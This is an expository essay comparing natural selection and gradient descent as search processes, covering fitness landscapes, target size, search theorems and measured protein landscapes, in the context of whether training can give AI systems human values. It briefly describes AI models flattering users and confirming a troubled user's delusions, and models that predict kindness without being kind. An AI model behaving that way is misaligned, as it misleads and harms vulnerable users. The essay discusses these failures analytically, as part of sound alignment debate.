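# When search processes reliably find narrow targets, and what that means for giving AI systems human values

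## Selection, gradient descent and the dispute over hitting human values

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave different numbers of offspring. Engineers use gradient descent to train nearly all modern neural networks. Both are search processes, meaning they try variants and keep some according to a criterion. Both produce things that random guessing almost never would, such as a working eye or a program that translates Finnish. Both also stop fairly often at one result when a better one exists.

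AI developers want systems with values that people could live with, and gradient descent is their main tool for giving systems those values. People disagree about whether it can work, which depends partly on how well search processes find targets that make up a tiny share of all possible outcomes. A target here is the set of outcomes that count as success, and nobody needs to have chosen it in advance. For example, no one specified the eye before it evolved, but biologists can still ask how likely evolution was to produce one.

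### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short list of conditions for natural selection in 1970, and Arthur (2026) explains them in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits. Without that resemblance, a long-beaked finch might leave more offspring, but they would be no more likely than other finches to have long beaks.

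With two kinds of finch the arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of birds with long beaks and s their advantage in fitness, roughly the extra offspring they leave. Then one generation changes p by

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly all the birds are alike, so the change starts slowly, speeds up while the population is mixed, and slows again as the long beaks take over. With a 1 percent advantage, the long-beaked form goes from 1 bird in 100 to 99 in 100 in about 920 generations (ignoring luck, which matters a lot while the form is rare).

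Mutation, not selection of this kind, produces long beaks, and mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Together, mutation and selection become a search because new variation keeps arising among the survivors of each round, so improvements accumulate. Arthur contrasts this with gravel falling through finer and finer meshes, which resembles selection because only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but produces no new stones.

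### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, its parameters. Put in a photograph and out comes, say, a probability that it shows a dog. Training begins with the parameters at more or less random values, so the first answers are useless. A formula called the loss turns the error into a single number. The computer then works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the update rule is

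s → s − η∇L,

where s is the whole list of parameters, ∇L the gradient of the loss and η a small number, the learning rate, that sets the size of the step.

A toy network with one parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)² has its lowest loss at w = 3. At w = 0, the slope is −6. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the first update moves w to 0.6, the second to 1.08 and the third to about 1.46, and the steps keep shrinking as the slope flattens. Real training does this with billions of parameters. It usually computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data, which is why the full name is stochastic gradient descent.

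The resemblance to evolution is more than a figure of speech. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points to an equation that the geneticist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the average of some set of traits in a population, W̄ is average fitness, and G describes how much heritable variation the population has in each trait. The average moves uphill on fitness by an amount that depends on the available variation, which makes this gradient ascent with G in place of the learning rate. Grimmer proves that several standard training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, become faithful simulations of an evolving population once the right kind of random drift is added. The proof covers asexual populations with continuously varying genotypes. (Sex complicates things because mating breaks up combinations of genes that work well together.) The two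 processes can therefore take the same kind of step, but the mathematics doesn't determine what they are climbing or where they end up.

### Where the two differ

A population holds many genotypes at once, so different parts of it can occupy different regions of the space of possibilities. Selection also depends on this variety. In Lande's equation, a population of identical clones has a G of zero and does not respond to selection until mutation supplies some differences. A training run keeps only one list of parameters, which each update overwrites. Engineers may start several runs and keep the best network, which adds a little selection between runs, but networks do not compete within a run.

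Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how they produce new variants. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection acts on them only through the survival and reproduction of the organisms that carry them. Gradient descent computes the direction of improvement before each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, quantify the difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that everything natural selection stored about building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, and accumulated at a few bits per generation, while gradient descent computes a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters from every batch of text. They also note that selection has the advantage of being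 able to change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers inside an architecture that engineers have fixed.

Arthur considers the objection that a process with directed variation isn't selection, but sees little harm in extending the term to cover it, since animal breeders also steer variation. The label matters less here than a limit that selection and gradient descent share. A gradient is the slope at the current point, so it carries no information about what lies beyond the next rise.

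Natural selection has no designer, and fitness is a count of offspring rather than an aim. Developers, however, want something from a training run. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues for this reason that dog breeding is the better comparison, since breeders choose the conditions in which their animals succeed or fail, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *the evolution argument sucks*, replies that gradient descent has no goals either and merely performs the optimisation. This is true of the algorithm, but the developers still have a goal, which can influence the search only through the data, the network design and the loss that they pick.

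### Wright's landscape

The usual way to picture this comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who presented it at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in 1932. Wright had published the underlying theory a year earlier, and Gavrilets's *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* describes the 1932 paper as an attempt to explain it without technicalities. According to Pigliucci's *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (2008), the congress's organiser, E. M. East, feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures.

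Wright began by counting the possible combinations of genes. Higher organisms were then estimated to have 1,000 genes or more. Even with only two versions of each, 1,000 genes allow about 10³⁰¹ combinations, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. A living population therefore occupies, in Wright's words, "an infinitesimal portion of the field of possible gene combinations". This raises the question of how evolution reaches the rest.

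Wright drew small cases to show how gene combinations are connected. Five genes with two versions each give 32 combinations, and each combination has five neighbours one change away and ten more two changes away. Giving every combination a height equal to its fitness produces a fitness landscape. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a map from each genotype to its fitness, with neighbouring genotypes one mutation apart. Wright estimated that an accurate drawing for a real species would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he drew a two-dimensional contour map with hills and valleys.

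Whether there is one hill or many depends on epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. If the effects of mutations simply add up, a helpful mutation helps whatever the others are, and every uphill route leads to the same peak. But if two mutations are each harmful alone and helpful together, a genotype with neither may be a local peak, where every neighbour is worse even though a better genotype is two mutations away. Wright believed that genes that work well in one combination often do harm in another, and *Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, a book chapter on the diagram, reports that he estimated there were 10⁸⁰⁰ peaks.

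Wright wrote that in such terrain "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but there may be countless higher peaks across the valleys. The first step towards any of them lowers fitness, so selection removes the individuals that take it and keeps the population on the peak it has already reached.

Wright proposed that a species could escape a lower peak if it were divided into small, partly isolated groups, where selection has less control over which genes spread. Chance alone changes how common each gene is in a group (biologists call this genetic drift), and occasionally this carries a group across a valley to the foot of a higher peak. Selection then moves the group up that peak, and its migrants spread the successful combination of genes. Grimmer traces the idea to Wright's years at the US Department of Agriculture, where he had concluded that the best cattle came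 from breeding many small herds separately and sending out the superior bulls. The British statistician R. A. Fisher thought drift unimportant and expected large populations to climb steadily. Biologists had still not settled how often Wright's mechanism operates in nature when Pigliucci reviewed the question in 2008. Pigliucci also distrusted the landscape picture itself, because a drawing of hills is a poor guide to a space with thousands of dimensions, where there may be a way around a valley that the drawing doesn't show. Biologists have since measured parts of real landscapes, and their results bear on both objections.

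Gradient descent can be pictured the same way, but upside down. The loss landscape assigns an error to every setting of a network's parameters, and training moves downhill on it. The same worry applies, because the slope is zero at the bottom of any hollow, not just the deepest. In both landscapes, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall is called a local optimum.

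### How developers train a language model

The AI systems in this dispute are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Their training has two stages.

In pretraining, the network is given text, "the entire Internet's worth" in Buckman's phrase (*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*). At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that follows, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. Nothing in this stage rewards good conduct. A network that predicts text well can continue a threat as readily as an apology, because its training text contains both.

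Post-training then pushes the model towards the behaviour that developers want. In one method, people give feedback by picking the better of two answers, and engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In another version, an AI system judges the answers, guided by written principles. Answers in mathematics and programming can be judged more easily, since a computer can check the result or run the tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large panel of experts, found that capability improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

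Developers may want a model to be honest and to genuinely care about the user, but no formula computes either quality. They train instead on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as a rater's click, a reward model's prediction of that click, or a passed test. Gradient descent responds only to the proxy, so if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will produce confidence. The selective-breeding post gives the example of flattery, in which some models confirm a troubled user's delusions, and attributes it to a training objective that also rewards being pleasant to use.

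Even a perfect measure could score only what the model does during training. Networks with quite different inner workings may earn the same score there and behave differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model can predict what kind people will say without being kind, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The selective-breeding post agrees that a model can understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. But it argues that post-training does connect such concepts to behaviour, and it cites models that respond to distressed users by gently questioning an irrational belief. This is weak evidence because it only shows how models behave in familiar situations, which training can score.

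### The dispute

Some people argue that training will most likely give a very capable AI values that people would not accept. The acceptable values are a tiny fraction of those it could have. They are intricate, nobody can write them down as a loss function, and the available proxies fit many other sets of values equally well. Others reply that the size of a target would give the odds of hitting it only if training drew values at random. Developers aim training, and processes that follow a criterion regularly reach tiny targets, as natural selection did with the eye and gradient descent did with translation programs. The first side responds that it doubts whether developers can aim training at the right values. Nobody chose the eye as a goal, whereas developers need one particular outcome and can specify it only through a proxy.

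A target's small size alone does little to settle whether a search will reach it. The two sides need to estimate reachability, which Srivastava and colleagues define for evolution as the probability that a population starting from stated conditions arrives at a given genotype by successive improvements. Reachability can also be defined for a network in training. Which properties of the search, the landscape and the measure make reachability high for a small target?

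## How target size, slope and path length set the time to find a target

People who call a target too small to hit may mean its share of all possible outcomes, the chance that a particular search ends in it, or the time the search would need. These can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so it helps to distinguish them.

The share, p, is the number of acceptable outcomes divided by the number of all outcomes. It doesn't depend on the search method. Very small shares are easier to handle as bits of selection, log₂(1/p), which is the number of times you must halve the space to shrink it to the size of the target. A target with a share of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits, and one with a share of 1 in a million needs about 20.

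The chance of success, q, also depends on where the search starts, how it moves and what feedback it gets. Reachability is one such chance. For a single blind draw, q equals p, but for other searches q can take almost any value.

Whether a search will succeed and how long it will take are separate questions. A search can be certain to succeed and still need longer than the age of the universe. If a search fails 99 times in 100 but each run is quick enough, it makes sense to keep restarting it. When each run takes t steps and succeeds with probability q, repeated fresh runs need about t/q steps in total to find the target.

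### A string of 100 bits

Suppose exactly one string of 100 zeros and ones is correct. It makes up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all such strings, so finding it takes 100 bits of selection. Blind guessing takes 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion guesses per second, that is 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Now suppose that each string gets a score, equal to its number of correct digits. A simple form of hill climbing flips one digit at random, keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls. A random string has about 50 wrong digits, so half of all flips are improvements at first and the first one takes two tries on average. With 49 wrong digits left the next takes 100/49 tries, and so on until the last wrong digit, which takes 100. The total is

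100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450.

The target is as small as before, so finding it still takes 100 bits of selection. But a run of 1,000 flips now finds it 99.8 percent of the time, while 1,000 blind guesses have a chance of about 8 × 10⁻²⁸ of finding it.

The difference comes from the feedback. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so a method that gets only such answers needs at least 100 of them on average to identify an arbitrary 100-bit string. Flipping the digits in order from left to right takes exactly 100. Picking them at random takes longer, because some flips are wasted on digits that are already right. A blind guesser also gets an answer to each guess, but it is nearly always "no", which rules out only one string in 10³⁰.

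Coarser rewards make the climb longer. The table gives the average number of one-digit flips from a random start.

| What earns a reward | Average number of flips |
| --- | --- |
| Each correct digit | 450 |
| Each complete block of 10 digits | 34,000 |
| Each complete block of 20 digits | 13 million |
| Only the complete string | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A block with nine of its ten digits right scores nothing, so the search has to move randomly among the block's 1,024 settings until it reaches the right one. This assumes that it keeps changes that don't affect the score. If it kept only improvements, it would get stuck almost at once, because flipping a digit could raise the score only in a block with one wrong digit. If only the complete string earns a reward, there is no slope, and hill climbing is about 1 percent slower than blind guessing because it often returns to strings it has already tried.

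Enlarging the target speeds up a search without a slope far more than a search with one. Suppose any string with at most ten wrong digits will do. About 19 trillion strings then qualify, and the selection needed falls from 100 bits to 56. At a billion guesses per second, the time for blind guessing drops from 40 trillion years to about two years. Hill climbing with a reward for each correct digit drops from 450 flips to about 160.

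Arthur does a similar calculation for METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a phrase Richard Dawkins made famous as an example. At one guess per second, blind guessing would take about 10²⁵ years to find all 23 letters. A search that keeps each correct letter would take about ten minutes if it had to find the letters in a fixed order, and about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, if it could find them in any order.

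Living things are probably somewhere between those cases, since every intermediate form has to survive. Arthur compares this to the word game in which HEAD has to become TAIL one letter at a time, through real words only. The route through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL takes five steps, where four would do if nonsense words were allowed, and some pairs of words may have no route. Arthur also allows correct letters to mutate back into wrong ones. Above a certain mutation rate, the search loses correct letters as fast as it finds them and does no better than guessing, so a slope helps only if the search can keep the progress it makes.

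Gradient descent gets more information from a slope than this kind of hill climbing does. In a continuous version of the 100-digit problem, one gradient would give the right direction for all 100 settings at once. But if only the complete string were rewarded, the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere, and a better way of computing it would not help.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem for search in 1997. It applies to a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, where each way of assigning scores to candidates is one objective function. Averaged over all these functions, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well after the same number of tests, by any measure that depends only on the scores they have seen. Neither hill climbing nor any other method therefore has an advantage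 on this average.

This is because averaging over every possible function is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. The scores seen so far then carry no information about the rest, so every untested candidate is equally likely to score well. Hill climbing helps on some functions and hurts on others. For example, if each wrong digit earns a point but the correct string earns the top score, hill climbing moves to the string with all 100 digits wrong and stays there.

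The conclusion depends on averaging over all possible scoring functions. It also holds for a smaller set, provided the set includes every reshuffling of each function's scores among the candidates. The functions that count correct digits don't form such a set. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, one for each possible target, and hill climbing takes about 450 flips on any of them from a half-correct start. Hill climbing works without advance knowledge of the target because similar strings have similar scores, and a reshuffling would destroy that similarity. With scores from 0 to 100, there are 101 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, and the overwhelming majority look like noise.

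So the theorem doesn't apply to problems with this kind of structure, and many natural problems seem to have it. For example, a protein with one altered amino acid usually folds much as it did before, so the fitness of neighbouring genotypes tends to be related.

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves a limit on how many problems a fixed search method can do well on. A problem here is a target paired with a source of information, such as an objective function or a set of training data. Any pairing counts, even if the information is misleading. If a single blind sample hits the target with probability p, a fixed method can reach a success chance of at least q_min per query on at most a fraction p/q_min of these problems. For a single correct string of 100 bits and a success chance of 1 in 1,000, that fraction is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁸. Equivalently, a method can gain at least b bits over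 blind sampling on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all problems. The same limit applies if the problem is fixed and the search strategy is drawn at random.

Critics of the no free lunch theorems objected that real problems are not all equally likely. Montañez replies that favourable problems are few, however likely each one is to come up. That's true, but those few problems can still come up often. Montañez accepts that the distribution of real problems may lean towards the favourable ones, and that it must do so for a method to gain anything on average.

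I think another theorem in the same paper is more useful for understanding search, because it deals with how much the information reveals about the target.

If all targets are equally likely, the average chance of success per query is at most (I + 1) divided by the bits of selection needed, where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits the information source provides about the target. If a target needs 100 bits and the training data provide 20, the chance is at most 21 percent. A score that counts correct digits can provide all 100 bits. This is only an upper limit, because a particular method may be unable to use the available information.

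### Discovery without a slope

Evolution sometimes has to find functions that no existing gene performs even slightly, so selection has nothing to favour. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how the expected time to find such a function grows with the length L of the DNA sequence. Computer scientists distinguish sharply between polynomial and exponential growth. If the time grows polynomially, as L² for example, doubling the length quadruples the time, whereas if it grows exponentially, as 2ᴸ, each added base doubles it. Bacterial genes average about 1,000 bases, and fast-dividing bacteria could have gone through only about 10¹⁴ generations in 3.5 billion years.

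In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, the target is large, containing every sequence that differs from some ideal one in no more than a certain fraction of its positions. Outside the target, fitness is flat and mutations spread only by luck. They proved that discovery takes exponential time if that fraction is below three quarters, and polynomial time if it is above.

The threshold arises because DNA has four bases, so a random sequence matches the ideal one at about a quarter of its positions. Drift pulls every sequence back towards that level. When half the bases are right, a random mutation is three times as likely to spoil a right base as to repair a wrong one, because only one of the three possible changes to a wrong base corrects it. This is why the expected time stays exponential even if the population starts just a few mutations outside the target.

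Several obvious remedies fail in this model:

- Many populations can search in parallel, but if they start far from the target, a polynomial number of them still has a negligible chance of success in polynomial time.
- Many targets can lie scattered at random through the space, each with its own slope around it, and discovery can still take exponential time. The slopes begin too close to the targets for a wandering population to meet one.
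- Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up discovery by at most a factor proportional to L, which makes little difference to an exponential.

Gregory Valiant, Andrew Wan and colleagues proved a separate, more hopeful-sounding result about recombination. They considered a population in which each member is a setting of n yes-or-no variables, and meeting some overall condition gives a small advantage. With recombination, the whole population almost surely ends up meeting the condition, in a number of generations polynomial in n and in the inverse of the chance that a member met it at the start. This bound is useful if 1 in 1,000 members met the condition at the start, but not if the condition is a single string of 100 bits, because the inverse is then 2¹⁰⁰.

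Chatterjee and colleagues show that a steady supply of good starting points, which they call a regeneration process, does work. Gene duplication, for instance, can repeatedly produce spare copies of a working gene. If these copies start a fixed number of mutations from the new function, most drift away from it, but the proof shows that a polynomial number of attempts is enough for one to succeed with high probability, even without selection.

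The 100-bit string shows why both parts matter. Suppose the search is rewarded only for the complete string and starts with two wrong digits. In a single long run, the first flip makes a correct digit wrong 98 times in 100, and the search still takes about 2¹⁰⁰ flips on average, so the head start gains it almost nothing. But if the search returns to the starting string after every second flip, each attempt has a 2/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000, chance of success, and the search needs about 10,000 flips in all.

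This explains how evolution might find new functions close to old ones, but it explains functions far from all existing ones only if a chain of useful functions lies in between. Chatterjee and colleagues also mention that some functions may be common. In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated new ribozymes (RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions) from a large pool of random sequences. The ribozymes made up a large enough share of the pool for something close to blind search to find them, though Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that this can be the general explanation for long sequences.

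### Valiant's definition of evolvability

Chatterjee and colleagues fix a target and ask how long it takes to find, while the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks which kinds of behaviour selection can produce in a reasonable time. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats an organism as something that responds to circumstances, for example by making certain proteins when certain chemicals are present. The ideal function gives the best response to every circumstance. An organism's performance is how well its own responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the circumstances it meets.

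In each generation, the process tries a limited number of mutants and tests each on a limited number of experiences. A mutant that performs clearly better than the current function replaces it. If there isn't one, a mutant that performs about equally well may replace it. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets arbitrarily close to the ideal function with high probability, from any starting point and for any ideal function in the class. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences may grow only polynomially with the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the remaining error.

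Some classes of hypotheses are easy to evolve. Nock and Nielsen (2017) proved that a space of hypotheses with a suitable notion of distance (a normed vector space) is evolvable if mutations can combine to reach every point in it. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε².

Parity functions are a standard example of a class that fails. With 100 switches, the ideal response might be "yes" when an odd number of the switches in a hidden subset are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so this target also needs 100 bits of selection. If the switches are set at random, an organism that uses a wrong subset agrees with the ideal response exactly half the time, whether the subset has one mistake or fifty. Selection therefore has no slope to follow and has to search blindly.

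Yet the problem is easy for a student who sees the individual cases with the right response to each. Every case can be treated as an equation, and little more than 100 of them are enough to solve for the hidden subset. An average score hides this information. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) makes the general point that evolution in Valiant's sense is equivalent to a restricted form of statistical query learning, in which the learner gets only averages over many cases.

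### One peak and a very long climb

A target can be hard to reach even when the slope leads to it from everywhere. *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) shows that a population can take impractically long to climb a landscape with a single peak, even though uphill steps are available from every other point.

In these landscapes, one mutation can turn another from helpful to harmful, but two mutations can never do this to each other. This guarantees a single peak and a short path to it from every genotype, on which each gene that differs from the peak changes just once. But selection doesn't distinguish short paths from long ones. In one example with six loci (positions in the genome that can each take two forms), the peak is two steps from the start, but a population that always takes the fittest available mutation reaches it only after 14 steps.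 Each additional pair of loci more than doubles the length of the path, because the population has to cover the old distance twice and take two extra steps. For 2n loci, the path takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps.

With 120 loci this comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Srivastava and colleagues, repeating an illustration from Kaznatcheev, note that even if a new mutation took over the entire population every second, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

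The difficulty depends partly on the rule for choosing steps. Always taking the steepest step can be much slower than picking any improvement at random. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, studied landscapes where the loci have an order of dependence, so that the best form of each one depends only on those before it. The earliest locus that is still wrong can always be improved, and once corrected, it stays correct. With n loci, a search that picks at random among at most n improvements will choose that locus within about n steps on average, so it finishes within about n² steps on average, or 14,400 for 120 loci. Steepest ascent can take exponentially long on landscapes of the same type. Srivastava and colleagues note that the random rule also fails on some other single-peaked landscapes.

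*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs a landscape in which every uphill route from a certain starting point is exponentially long. No rule for choosing uphill steps can avoid the long climb from there, even with full knowledge of the landscape. The variables form a chain of groups of eight, and each group connects only to its neighbours. Because the connections are so sparse, algorithms that don't have to climb one step at a time can find the best point quickly.

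In rugged landscapes, mutations can reverse each other's effects. Kaznatcheev also claims that on the hardest of these landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in reasonable time, including processes that sometimes go downhill. This claim assumes that finding local optima is intractable in general, which complexity theorists have not proved. The results about long uphill routes don't need that assumption.

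Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from these constructions, because nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature or how common they are. They add that the models, which grew out of the study of fast search algorithms, grossly oversimplify what populations do. A real population doesn't always take the fittest mutation, for example, and its environment changes long before it could take 10¹⁸ steps.

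Kaznatcheev offers some candidates and cites long-term experiments with microbes in their support. On a hard landscape, the advantage of the best available mutation must shrink slowly as a population climbs, following a power law rather than an exponential decline. Biologists have linked that pattern to bacteria whose fitness keeps rising with no visible limit. This evidence is suggestive at best, because experiments have often found that beneficial mutations help less in organisms that are already fit, which could also produce a long, slow rise on an ordinary landscape. Even if a population on one of Kaznatcheev's paths failed to reach the peak, it would get fitter at every step, so it need not be badly adapted.

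## Rugged landscapes and getting stuck at local peaks

A local peak stops a population from climbing higher, while a long climb only delays it. Wright guessed that real landscapes are full of such peaks, but for most of a century nobody could check. Biologists can now measure hundreds of thousands of related genotypes in one experiment. On some of the rugged landscapes they have mapped, most simulated populations reach high peaks, and on others most stop far below.

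### Sign epistasis

Epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on other mutations, comes in several kinds. The table gives invented fitness values for two mutations, A and B, where ab is the genotype with neither.

| Genotype | No epistasis | Magnitude epistasis | Sign epistasis | Reciprocal sign epistasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
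| aB | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| AB | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With magnitude epistasis, the size of a mutation's effect depends on the other mutation, but both always help. With sign epistasis, a mutation can switch between helping and harming. Here A lowers fitness by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.1 once B is present, so a population at ab can still reach AB if it acquires B first. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation reverses the other's effect. Here each lowers fitness alone, but the two together raise it, so ab is a local peak even though AB is 30 percent fitter.

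Any landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. The following argument adapts a proof in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026). Suppose we walk from one peak to another, changing only the sites where they differ, one at a time, and always moving to the fittest genotype available. The first step goes down because it leaves a peak, and the last goes up because it reaches one, so at some point an upward step comes right after a downward one. Making those two mutations in the opposite order takes us through a different intermediate, which must be even less fit because we chose the fittest one available. Both intermediates are therefore less fit than the genotypes before and after them, like Ab and aB in the last column of the table.

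The converse fails because a third site can provide a path around the valley, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* notes. Suppose a mutation C raises the fitness of ab from 1.0 to 1.05, and AbC has a fitness of 1.1, ABC 1.2 and AB 1.3. A population at ab can then reach AB by gaining C, A and B in that order and then losing C. This path takes four steps instead of two, but each step increases fitness. If aBC is less fit than ABC, the landscape has only one peak.

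Counting cases of reciprocal sign epistasis reveals little about the number of peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report a theorem that a landscape with n peaks must have at least n − 1 cases. But with enough sites, a landscape can have a single peak even when almost any randomly chosen pair of sites shows reciprocal sign epistasis. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) finds that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can differ substantially in their number of peaks, because the pattern of interactions among the sites also matters.

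### Three model landscapes

Before the large experiments, theorists studied ruggedness mainly in random landscapes. The House-of-Cards model gives every genotype an independent random fitness, so neighbouring genotypes are no more similar in fitness than any two chosen at random. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all n of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(n + 1). With nine sites and four possible letters at each, every genotype has 27 neighbours, so on average 1 in 28 is a peak. The average peak is fitter than 28/29, or about 97 percent, of all genotypes, but about 9,000 of the 262,144 genotypes are fitter still.

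These landscapes are surprisingly easy to cross. The number of possible routes between two genotypes grows so fast with distance that, if the difference in fitness is large enough, there is probably a route along which fitness increases at every step. Srivastava and colleagues report that with four possible letters at each of many sites, an uphill path leads to the average peak from 52.8 percent of all genotypes, which make up the peak's adaptive basin. Basins of different peaks can overlap because a population often has more than one uphill step available.

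In the NK model, each of N sites contributes to fitness, and its contribution depends on its own state and that of K other sites. If K is zero, the effects add up and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, every site interacts with every other, which gives a House-of-Cards landscape. A small K gives fairly few peaks, but as the number of sites grows and K stays the same, the chance that any uphill path connects two distant genotypes falls to zero. Each site interacts with so few others that some pairs show reciprocal sign epistasis in every genetic background, so changing other sites first doesn't unblock the path. Suppose a route has to change 50 separate pairs of sites, and each pair has a 10 percent chance of blocking it in this way. The probability that the route is open is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

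The Rough Mount Fuji model adds noise to a smooth hill. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, use the version

F(x) = −D(x, x*) + η,

where D counts the sites at which genotype x differs from a reference genotype x*, and η is a random number drawn afresh for each genotype. The standard deviation of η, called σ, sets the ruggedness. Mathematicians have shown that with many sites, even a slight overall slope makes the reference genotype accessible with high probability.

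Smoothing a House-of-Cards landscape can therefore open or close the long paths, depending on how it is done. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone is a poor predictor of access to peaks.

They also describe a pattern of epistasis that guarantees that peaks on rugged landscapes can be reached. Suppose each mutation becomes less beneficial, or more harmful, as other mutations accumulate. At a peak, every mutation present must be helping, or losing it would raise fitness. Each would help even more if fewer of the others were present, so a population that starts with none of them can acquire them in any order and gain fitness at every step. In *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, Das, Direito and colleagues (2020) found that peaks were similarly accessible in a model of antibiotic resistance, where each mutation protects against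 the drug but slows growth without it. Their landscape is nearly smooth at low and high doses and very rugged in between, but uphill paths lead to every peak from the wild type, the ordinary form without any of the mutations.

### Measured landscapes

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys antibiotics such as penicillin. Together, the mutations raise resistance about 100,000-fold. A population could acquire them in 120 different orders, but four of the five fail to increase resistance in some combinations. As a result, natural selection can follow only the 18 orders in which every mutation increases resistance. They found that many of those 18 are very improbable and concluded that protein evolution may be largely repeatable.

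But all 120 orders end at the same highly resistant enzyme, and one open route is enough to reach it. So this experiment shows limits on how evolution reaches the enzyme more than on whether it does. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, starts from a wider count of 18 billion routes, including 27 in which resistance rises at every step. This count must include routes that undo mutations, since five mutations have only 120 orders. Roy found that allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged opens more routes.

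Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, studied another bacterial enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), which the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, and with four options for each letter, there were 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. They grew these together in the drug and sequenced the population before and after to see which had become more common. This gave them the fitness of 99.7 percent of the variants. The enzyme did not work in 93 percent of them.

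Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected network of 135,178 genotypes, consisting of working variants and their immediate neighbours. It had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the wild type. They classed 74 peaks as high, with at least a hundred times the wild type's resistance. They then simulated a million adaptive walks, in which a population moves from one genotype to the next by mutation. In a species as numerous as *E. coli*, these steps almost always raise fitness. Although only 14 percent of the peaks were high, 76.5 percent of the walks ended on a high peak.

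The basin of a typical high peak contained 69 percent of the genotypes, meaning those with an uphill path to it, while the basin of a typical low peak contained only 28 genotypes. Two high peaks shared, on average, 90 percent of their basins. The amino acid at position 27 of the protein explains much of this. It is aspartic or glutamic acid in nearly all working variants, and 78 percent of the walks to high peaks began by acquiring one of the two. These acids are chemically alike and have similar DNA codes, which helps to merge the basins of the peaks that contain them.

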